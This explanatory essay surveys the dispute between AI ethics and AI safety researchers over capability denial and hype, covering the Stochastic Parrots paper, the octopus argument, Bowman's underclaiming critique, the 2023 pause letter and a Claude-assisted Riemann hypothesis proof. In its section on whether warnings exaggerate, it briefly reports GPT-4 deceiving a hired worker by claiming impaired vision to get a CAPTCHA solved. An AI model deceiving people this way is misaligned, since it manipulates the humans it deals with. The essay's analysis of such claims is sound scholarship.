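# The accusations of capability denial and hype between AI ethics and AI safety

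## The two camps, the 2021 paper and the two accusations

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates concerned about the harm artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics work mainly on the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, labour exploitation, surveillance and concentrated power. People in AI safety work mainly on severe risks from increasingly capable systems, up to loss of human control and human extinction. Since 2021, some safety advocates have accused well-known ethics critics of denying abilities that AI systems plainly have, while those critics have accused safety advocates of exaggerating the abilities and so helping the companies that sell AI.

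The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train these models on a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, then usually train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A model answers a user's question by producing one predicted piece of text at a time.

### Who belongs where

The two communities do study different things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Words for racial disparity, facial recognition and lack of recourse (having no way to contest an automated decision) appeared only in the ethics papers. Words for catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks appeared only in the safety papers. But both groups worked on making models' inner workings understandable,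 on giving AI systems human values, and on the problem of benchmarks that overstate what a system can do. Their shared concern about benchmarks counts against the idea that only one side cares whether claims about capability are true.

The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are rough. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says the two camps differ mostly in emphasis. He is a mathematician who has tried to work in both fields and admits he leans towards safety. He also advises against calling their concerns "near-term" and "long-term", since many experts now expect dangerous systems within years. Many people who build, study or regulate AI belong to neither camp, and accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, disagree with both.

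Still, the labels reflect a real social divide. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of research collaborations stay within one community or the other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had thought the two names meant nearly the same thing. Within months, according to Häggström, he told an audience that the two communities "despise each other".

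### A paper and two dismissals

In autumn 2020 seven authors wrote a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. They included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's AI ethics team. Models were growing fast, from 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in Google's BERT in 2019 to 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

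Google ordered the authors to withdraw the paper, and the two sides gave different accounts in emails reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru wrote that more than 30 researchers had received the draft for comment and that the company's press and policy staff had raised no objection in two months. She said Google then called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper by 27 November. A manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, she wrote, but she was not allowed to know who had made them. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before the submission deadline, although the company requires two weeks, and that they had ignored newer work on efficient models and on reducing bias. The published version does discuss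 compressed models and energy-efficient research, but it has much less on ways to reduce bias.

Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone consulted in the review. Google treated this as a resignation. On 2 December Gebru announced on Twitter that the company had fired her, and more than 1,500 academic researchers protested, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Fortune (2020) reported that both sides agreed the departure followed the request to withdraw the paper.

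Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reports that Google said she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell had been using automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Her firing is less directly linked to the paper than Gebru's exit, because Google's stated reason was her conduct during the dispute over that exit.

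The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021 under four names, including the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". According to a note at the end, some authors had to remove their names because their employer required it. By then, two of the four listed authors had lost their jobs at a company whose technology they were criticising. That probably partly explains why these critics respond to large claims about AI by looking first at who profits from them.

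### What the paper covers

Most of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is about the harms of large language models and who bears them. It begins with energy use, citing an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The paper argues that those who suffer first from a warming climate seldom benefit from the models. The Maldives may be largely under water by 2100, and nobody was building models of comparable size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. The financial cost also shuts poorer research groups out of the field.

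The next set of harms comes from the training text. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, whose American users were 67% male and 64% aged 18 to 29 in a 2016 survey. The makers of another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and so lost some pages that LGBTQ people had written for each other. Models trained on such text pick up its slant. BERT, for instance, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warns of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect more data than anyone could describe afterwards. Without a description, nobody can trace a harm to its source.

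Fluent machine text can also mislead, because people are so used to finding a speaker's intention behind words that they find one there too, and trust the text accordingly. In the paper's worst example, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" on Facebook in Arabic, translation software rendered it in Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

The famous phrase comes from this discussion of fluency. The authors describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Stochastic means random according to a probability distribution, so the parrot need not repeat anything word for word.

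"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" states flatly that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on language tests. It notes that some high scores had collapsed once researchers removed accidental cues from the test questions. It also draws on a 2020 argument by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller that understanding is the ability to map language to something outside language, which a system cannot learn from text alone because text contains only linguistic form. The paper grants that large models had overtaken earlier systems on a wide range of benchmarks, but it leaves open how far the lack of understanding limits performance. It says models succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating linguistic form, without listing those tasks, and readers have since taken this claim in two ways. It rules out very little if the tasks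 include nearly everything people do with text, but it is a strong prediction about capability if they are few.

### Where the phrase came from

In the interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender says the metaphor was meant to make vivid that language models handle only the form of language. Bender prefers to trace it to the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, since real parrots surely have inner lives of some kind. The authors felt unsure of their footing in that part of the paper. In late 2020, few people used language models to write text for others to read. The models mostly served as components in larger systems, such as transcription programs that used them to choose between likely word sequences.

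By Bender's account, the metaphor was not originally meant as an attack on AI safety. The paper is consistent with this, since it does not mention extinction or loss of control. Its acknowledgements also thank Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who both worked at OpenAI while the authors were drafting it. Its complaint about hype is about people, including researchers, who mistake high benchmark scores for understanding.

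Bender says in the interview that some people invested in AI took "stochastic parrot" as an insult to the machines, then began using it to insult people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u". The American Dialect Society named it the AI-related word of the year for 2023. In October 2026, Salvaggio (2026) called it an "increasingly contested analogy".

### The two accusations

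Capability denial is the charge that someone claims, or lets others infer, that AI systems can do less than they can. A capability here is what a system can be shown to do on a task, regardless of its inner workings. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Samuel Bowman used a narrower and politer term, "underclaiming", for scholarly claims that make the best current systems look less capable than they are. Others are blunter. A commenter on *Capabilities Denial*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the post's proposal as treating people who deny AI capabilities as science deniers. The political scientist Yascha Mounk treats the sentence "AI is just a stochastic parrot" as denialism in his essay *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*.

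"Denial" suggests a refusal to look at evidence, and that claim about motive needs its own evidence. Someone can underestimate current systems because the last one they tried was two years old. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the dismissal of AI ethics as a community of "AI capability deniers" as an example of oversimplification.

The opposing accusation is hype, meaning claims that make systems look more capable, or closer to some great power, than the evidence supports. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines hype more strictly, as any performance claim, capability narrative or system description that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. Critics of AI safety add that the exaggeration helps the companies. In a November 2026 interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru argued that the billionaires who fund AI have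 warned of extinction for as long as they have been funding it, and that their message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and apocalypse if they do not. This argument combines two claims, that the warnings overstate AI and that the companies gain from them. Either could be true without the other; for example, a company can profit from an accurate warning.

The two accusations also have different standards. Whether a charge of capability denial is right depends on what systems can do, while a charge of hype depends on the evidence the speaker had. Both accusations can therefore be right about the same system in the same year. A forecast can also be hype when someone makes it and still come true, so a later breakthrough does not by itself show that everyone who predicted it had good evidence.

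### Four questions in one quarrel

Much of the heated disagreement comes from treating separate questions as one. For example, whether a program can translate is easy to test by having bilingual readers score its translations. Testing whether it translates reliably takes many more sentences, including some with dialect, slang and typing errors, and the arrest over "good morning" shows how serious a single failure can be. Whether it understands, in Bender and Koller's sense, depends on whether it maps the words to something outside language, and on their view a good test score does not prove that it does. Whether anyone should build or use it depends on the energy, the data, the workers, the alternatives, and what happens to people when it goes wrong. A person can consistently think that the program translates very well, understands nothing, and should not be used in a police station.

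Capability denial is an accusation about performance and reliability. Saying "it does not understand" or "do not use it" is not capability denial by itself. Such statements can still draw the accusation because it also covers letting others infer that a system performs poorly. Someone who hears that a chatbot is only a parrot may well conclude that it cannot write a working program. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far the speaker is responsible for that conclusion.

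The accusation of hype is also about performance and reliability, but it covers systems that do not exist yet, since many safety warnings are forecasts. Bender also applies it to claims that machines understand. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that "AI" is a marketing term that has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that talk of machines that think or learn gets its force from science fiction. The added claim about who profits belongs with the question of building and use.

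The two sides can talk past each other. For example, a safety advocate might point to a hard task that a model has just done, and a critic might reply that the model understands nothing and that its data centre is draining the local water supply. Both may be right, but neither has answered the other. Some critics now separate whether models work from other questions about them. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, write that the issue is not whether language models work but "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, distinguish what the systems do from when and whether to use them.

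### The dispute from 2021 to 2026

The parrots paper and Bowman's paper on underclaiming both date from 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the parrots paper's listed authors replied on 31 March. A one-sentence public statement on extinction risk followed in May. Bender and Alex Hanna, a former Google ethics researcher, published an essay against "end-of-humanity hype" in August 2023 and their book *The AI Con* in May 2025. Bender includes both in *Media*, her list of publications and press. Häggström's essay of June 2024, Roytburg and Miller's study of December 2025 and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's of March 2026 are about the divide itself. In 2026 Bender returned to the phrase "stochastic parrots" and its critics in *Stochastic Parrots* (May), Mitchell did so in a separate essay, and Gebru's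 interview with Duran appeared on 5 November.

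## The charge that ethics critics deny what AI systems can do

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" relies on Bender and Koller's 2020 argument about understanding. Whether the critics deny what AI systems can do depends largely on how much that argument implies about performance.

### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey, written as a set of pairs (e, i). They define understanding an expression e as recovering the intention i behind it. Intentions concern things outside language, which can be physical, like a window that someone wants opened, or abstract, like a bank account.

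Their second premise is that a language model learns only to predict strings, so its training data contain only linguistic form. The third is that form alone carries too little information for a learner to work out how expressions relate to things outside them. Together, the premises imply that a language model cannot learn meaning, even in principle.

A thought experiment supports the third premise. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and poses as B. It can handle small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can answer "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote such things, and A may well take the reply as B's.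 Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help. GPT-2, a 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's question.

Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text would be enough, not even the enormous amount on the internet, because people constantly talk about new things and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This argument works against an octopus that memorizes, but it is weaker against one that finds a general pattern and applies it to new cases. Even a perfect pattern, though, would not tell the octopus which object on the beach is a coconut, and that is what counts under their definition.

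The second premise no longer fits most of the systems people argue about. Bender and Koller say their argument does not cover models that also learn from images or other information about the world. They grant that even program code can contain some of this information. Unit tests pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, and a learner able to interpret them would have partial access to what the code means. Since developers now train chatbots on much more than predicting text, the conclusion does not automatically apply to them.

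The definition also implies very little about performance. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn translation from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. If such programs became accurate, they write, the surprising lesson might be that accurate translation does not require understanding.

Elsewhere they do make predictions, including that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". In an appendix, they had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", got answers that included seven and ten, and argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". These predictions require the further assumption that a system without access to the world cannot imitate someone who has it, and only experiments can show whether that is true.

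### Bowman on underclaiming

The first careful version of the charge, Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), accepts the conclusion of Bender and Koller's octopus argument, calling their core claim "sound and important," but objects to how other researchers used it. Bowman points out that, under their definition, a translation program could have a rich internal model of the world, consult it for every sentence, and still count as working without meaning, as long as it had built the model from text. Yet several papers cited Bender and Koller as if they had shown that particular models perform badly. One used their argument to motivate a new training technique, which could not have solved the problem because the model would still learn from form alone.

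Much of Bowman's paper is about old evidence. In 2017 two researchers automatically altered a reading test called SQuAD in ways that fooled the programs of the day but not people. The best program they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 and 50 on two altered versions. XLNet, a model from 2019, scored 89 on the original and 69 and 77 on the altered versions, roughly halving the error rate. Researchers kept citing the 2017 failures as facts about "current deep learning systems".

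Bowman then sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed the weaknesses of language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was almost three years, though he found a lag of two years at another conference later in 2021. The delay mattered because models were changing quickly. On a Winograd test, in which a model must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance. DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have studied with nearly the same tools, scored 96%.

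Some tests also exaggerate failure because of how they are built. If researchers keep only the questions that a model got wrong, the model scores zero on the resulting test no matter how good it is. A careful person could also score zero on a test built this way, since people disagree about many of the answers.

Bowman applies a version of this criticism to the parrots paper. Bender and colleagues cite a method for removing accidental cues from tests that uses weak models to filter out questions, and Bowman objects that this can distort scores by any amount. The criticism is fair, but there is other evidence that models rely on such cues. Bender and Koller had described a study in which BERT did well on a test of arguments, then fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions so that certain words no longer gave away the answer.

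Bowman's first argument against understating what AI systems can do should appeal to people in AI ethics. A manager who sees a program sort job applications well has little reason to trust a researcher who says it does not understand language. The manager will then probably ignore the same researcher's accurate warning that the program discriminates. Bowman relies on the plausibility of this argument and does not document a case.

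His second answer is that nobody can prepare for upheavals in medicine or law, or for the catastrophic risks that AI safety researchers describe, without an accurate picture of present abilities. He adds that if the fears of catastrophe are mistaken, language researchers should correct them, and that they also need credibility to do that.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should state three things:

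- what kind of model failed;
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best current one;
- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

He deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers try to carry successes over to the next model and to leave failures behind.

When Bowman circulated a draft, one reader agreed that his examples were errors but doubted that the researchers who made them were trying to fight hype. Researchers often stress a flaw in existing systems because they are about to present a fix, and the author of a broad survey may simply copy an old description. Bowman conceded that his explanation was too charitable to some of the researchers, but he kept it in the published paper. The passage in the parrots paper is a clear exception, but if the reader was right, most of Bowman's examples reveal little about AI ethics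 because they come from ordinary technical papers by people who wanted to publish.

### From conference papers to magazines

Journalists later extended this complaint about citations to a whole camp. In December 2024, Casey Newton's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer, divided critics of AI into those who believe it is "fake and sucks" and those, including Newton, who believe it is "real and dangerous". Newton pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the industry's plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars in a year, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. The user count and planned spending are poor evidence of capability, since people also buy things that do not work.

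The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered absurdly. Newton's better evidence was that GPT-4 later answered them all correctly. He accused the sceptics of focusing on what AI did badly while engineers extended what it could do.

Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, answered that a model can get a published example right, perhaps because the example is now in its training data, and still make the same kind of mistake. Testing this requires new questions of the same kind, which Newton did not supply. Marcus also rejected the choice between calling AI fake and calling it dangerous, because a system that gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda or help the military pick targets. He expects machines with general human-level intelligence to arrive eventually, though not soon and not through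 language models alone. Newton had admitted that Marcus does not exactly say AI is fake, but had blamed him for giving arguments to people who do.

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and calls himself a sceptic, replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, which sorts sceptics into eight groups and gives Marcus a category of his own. Only one group, mostly journalists hostile to Silicon Valley, comes close to Newton's description. Riley puts Gebru and Bender in another group and says they "absolutely do not believe that AI is fake". He means that they regard AI, and the people who build it, as powerful and dangerous. So they don't think AI is trivial, but they could still underrate what the systems can do on particular tasks.

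Dan Kagan-Kans criticized Bender more directly in early 2026. His Transformer article *The left is missing out on AI* quotes four left-leaning magazines that describe language models as mere word predictors. He traces the idea to Bender and argues that her view is a philosophical definition, which no improvement in the models could change. He writes that Bender knows this, but that people who repeat the idea third-hand think they are talking about measured abilities. He compares them to conservatives who used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That figure is accurate, but it does not show that the gas has little effect. Similarly, "it only predicts the next word" describes a process without showing how much it can achieve.

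This is the most persuasive form of the charge, because it explains how a defensible claim about meaning can lead to a bad forecast. Kagan-Kans cites the magazine n+1, which predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall. Three much stronger models came out within weeks. This is evidence against n+1, but it counts against Bender only if she encouraged the inference from meaning to forecast or let it stand.

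Gita Jackson's reply, Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, partly confirms the complaint. Jackson writes that a simple calculation stays simple even when repeated billions of times, and that the models therefore cannot reason. As evidence, Jackson says generative AI frequently miscounts the letter R in "strawberry", but names no model or date. The example therefore fails Bowman's rule, and a spelling mistake would not show much about reasoning anyway. Most of the essay, though, is about who gains from the technology. Jackson has watched writing jobs disappear and thinks AI has mainly benefited the people making money from it, an objection that better models would not answer.

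### What Bender and her co-authors have claimed

In *Stochastic Parrots*, her May 2026 answer to critics, Bender says the title phrase is a description, not a hypothesis or a ranking. If so, no test score can refute it, but nobody can use it to conclude that a model will fail at a task either.

One sentence in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper is open to challenge. Bender and colleagues wrote that text from a language model is not grounded in "any model of the world" because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to doubt that the system has intentions or a picture of its reader, but it does not show that the system cannot build an internal model of the world from text.

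Researchers can investigate whether a system contains a model of the world by looking for one in its internal activity, then altering it to see whether the output changes to match. Bender and Koller had already listed findings from the first step, but these showed only that language models' internal states contained information about grammar and about which words have similar meanings, which is far less than a model of the world. Kagan-Kans asserts that large-scale prediction forces systems to represent the world, and Jackson fairly objects that Kagan-Kans presents no evidence. If systems do represent the world, the sentence in the parrots paper is false on its plain reading. Bender could still say that a model built from text is not "grounded", but this would again be a point about definitions.

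The critics have also made some ordinary claims about what systems cannot do. Bender and Koller's remark about adding three and five has held up worst. It covers only models trained purely to predict text, so today's systems do not test it directly, but it was a badly wrong guide to what language models would soon do in mathematics. A footnote in the parrots paper forecasts that automatic captions "likely may never be good enough" to replace human ones. It also says that Deaf communities sometimes prefer human captions together with a sign-language interpreter, so counting wrong words would not be enough to test the forecast.

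Bender's 2026 article on artificial intelligence contains a subtler case. To translate "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French, software must work out who "they" are, because French pronouns have gender. Bender writes that programs can approximate the answer from patterns in text, but that finding it in the general case requires understanding. The Winograd test uses this kind of problem, and DeBERTa had scored 96% on it years earlier. The words "in the general case" make the claim defensible, but a reader would not learn from the passage how good the approximation had become. This is a mild instance of what Bowman calls underclaiming.

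Bender and Hanna also write in *The AI Con*, as quoted in Transformer, that "AI is not going to replace your job" but will make it much worse. Bender's own article reports that translators lost work after ChatGPT appeared, and that offers of lower-paid work correcting machine translations partly replaced it. At least for some translators, this supports the prediction that AI will make jobs worse but counts against the prediction that it won't replace them.

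Bender distrusts the word "capabilities" altogether. The 2026 article argues that claims about capabilities stretch results from a limited set of test questions into general abilities like reasoning, without any theory of how the system produces its answers. It cites Bowman as one of the "LLM-promoters" who call the source of these abilities mysterious. The objection is reasonable when a company announces that its model can reason because it passed an exam, but it is much weaker against a claim that a system did a particular thing that anyone can inspect.

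Some critics have begun to find the parrot metaphor a hindrance. In *On Flocks*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio writes that he is stepping back from using it for agents, systems in which language models carry out tasks such as writing software, often with several models working together. He still thinks the metaphor is broadly right about how models produce text, but he found that people often stop listening when they hear it. When he wrote that critics need not deny what the systems do, Bender asked what he thought the systems could do that she and her co-authors deny. He replied that the systems generate text, code and images, and sometimes give people what they ask for.

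Salvaggio argues that serious criticism never depended on the systems being useless, but he admits that plenty of lazy criticism does. Ray and Guest, also critics, describe one strand of the debate as "epistemic dismissal" that uses the parrot metaphor to counter hype. So the attitude that people object to when they make the charge does exist, even if they often attribute it to the wrong person.

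### The Riemann hypothesis

A recent result shows how much a success can settle about what AI systems can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

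The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code proves the actual hypothesis, as experts had already stated it in Lean, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files passed. The claim that language models can only do easy or familiar mathematics is therefore wrong. However, Claude produced the result with a professional number theorist, and checking the proof cannot show how much each contributed.

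One proof does not show how often Claude fails on similar problems. The failure rate matters less than usual in mathematics, because Lean rejects a faulty step before anyone relies on it. The Israeli police had no such check on the translation of "good morning". Someone could reasonably trust the proof completely and still not trust Claude to translate a suspect's messages.

The proof also does not show that Claude understands mathematics in Bender and Koller's sense. Lean checks that each line of symbols follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a system could pass that check without connecting the symbols to anything else. The proof's length is indirect evidence that Claude has an internal model of the objects involved, but a model built from text alone would not meet their definition. Their argument may not apply to Claude at all if Anthropic trained it on feedback from running code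 or checking proofs, since such feedback resembles the unit tests that they accept as partial access to meaning, but settling that would require details of the training.

Even the mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before they could follow it. Rubinstein has been writing a readable version with help from AI models. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

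Whether anyone should build or use such systems is a separate question. A critic can accept all 17 million lines and still object to the electricity Claude uses or to Anthropic training it on other people's writing.

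## The charge that safety advocates exaggerate AI in ways that help the companies

Bender, Gebru, Hanna and other critics who accuse safety advocates of hype make three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. They say that warnings of catastrophe describe AI systems as more capable than they are, that such descriptions bring AI companies money, prestige and favourable rules, and that the warnings draw attention away from harms people already suffer.

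Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that repeats a seller's claims about what a product can do and disputes only whether that is good. Such criticism can work as advertising. If a company says its software can change how anyone votes, a critic who warns that the software endangers democracy, without checking whether it works, helps the company sell it. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI and admitted that its own journalists were often fond of criti-hype. People in AI ethics can be guilty of it too, for instance if they warn that a camera reads emotions when it doesn't.

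### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The main public clash began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also asked for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm, and watermarks for synthetic media. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

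The letter opened by warning that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The first source in the footnote to that sentence was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which denies that language models understand anything.

Four of the cited experts objected, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had studied how existing AI affects decisions about climate change and nuclear war, said that AI could worsen those risks without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence citing them, not the whole letter. That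 defence fails for the parrots paper, because its authors rejected the description of AI in that sentence.

On 31 March the paper's listed authors published a joint reply. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they agreed with several recommendations, including watermarks, which they said they had proposed in 2021. But they thought the recommendations were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds.

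*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, is blunter about blame. It attributes harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and therefore urges regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

The critics also called the Future of Life Institute longtermist, meaning it gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. *Open Letter, Closed Minds* (Gellers, 2023) describes the exchange that followed on Twitter. Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, told Bender that it was not longtermist. Bender challenged him to reveal his funders and to stop publishing alarmist letters "dripping with xrisk-style AI hype" ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The question about funders was fair, because Elon Musk had signed the letter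 and Reuters reported that his foundation was a major donor to the institute, though Tegmark said Musk had no role in the drafting.

Gellers, a political scientist, thought the critics were attacking the people behind the letter because they wanted credit for proposals that both sides supported. He was guessing at their motive, and he gave too little weight to their objection to how the letter described AI. That description affects what a regulator would do. Someone worried about digital minds will want to control the training of new models, while someone worried about employers and police forces will want to control how those organizations use existing models.

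On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Bender tweeted that when "the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'" to distract people from data theft and wasted energy, everyone should pull off the mask, as in Scooby-Doo.

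### The charge from 2023 to 2026

Hanna and Bender set out the argument at length that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed existing harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software, then accused companies of using "junk science" to support talk of doom. Their targets included a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find sparks of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. Nobody could check OpenAI's claim because the company would not disclose the data.

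Hanna and Bender added that "AI doomers" cite this research. The pause letter, for example, cited the Microsoft paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 to support its claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". The institute was campaigning to restrain the companies, but it took its description of their product from them. This is very close to what Vinsel meant by criti-hype.

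Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres examined the ideas behind the warnings, which they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL. DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells this out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements aim to enhance human beings through technology, prepare for superhuman machines, spread into space, reason better, do the most good with one's resources, and protect the far future. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that these overlapping movements have roots in eugenics and inspire both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the fear of it. They also argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined purpose to test it against.

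In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the beliefs as loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. Even an accurate history of the seven movements would not show that their members are wrong about AI. The argument about testing is more useful, since it applies whatever the builders believe, and many safety advocates could accept it.

The publisher's summary of *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by Hanna and Bender, calls fears about AI "symptoms of the hype" that companies use to justify data theft and to replace meaningful work. Bender told KQED that the technology does not do what its sellers promise.

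In May 2026 the target was Senator Bernie Sanders, who is hostile to the companies. He had hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI with Tegmark and three other researchers, and had complained that governments had agreed to neither a pause nor a treaty. Bender and Hanna (2026) played and mocked clips of the event in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. Bender's main complaint was that Sanders began with what might happen "if" AI became smarter than people, then spoke as though the rich were already building a runaway train. Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, said the panel blamed an imaginary future machine for decisions made by the people who build and sell AI. Hanna regretted that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing.

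In her interview with Duran on 5 November 2026, Gebru said the warnings were increasing because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. Two weeks later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender told the Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7 that the new money could influence officials and steer regulation towards hypothetical dangers (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). She wanted policymakers to hear instead from people who live near data centres or whose bosses say a machine can do their job.

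### Whether the warnings exaggerate

In 2023 the critics had good reason to distrust what companies said about their models. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 described the model getting a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) by pretending to have impaired vision, a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others retold. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), the document left out the testers' prompts and interventions. This omission matters because deceiving someone with human help is weaker evidence of a model's abilities than planning and carrying out the deception alone.

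The critics could also point to many products that did not work. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022), by Deborah Raji and three co-authors, argued that many AI systems in use failed at their basic task, and that policymakers and ethicists too often assumed they worked. The paper remains good evidence that institutions buy software that does not work, but it came out before ChatGPT and can't be used to judge what a model released in 2026 can do.

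Some of the critics' own statements are now out of date. Hanna and Bender wrote in 2023 that language models have no understanding, "let alone the ability to reason". Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis refutes the claim about reasoning for current systems, on any ordinary meaning of "reason". Their complaint about secret training data does not apply to the proof either, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before and Claude cannot have copied the proof from its training data. This does not vindicate OpenAI's 2023 claims about GPT-4, which lacked the evidence they needed at the time.

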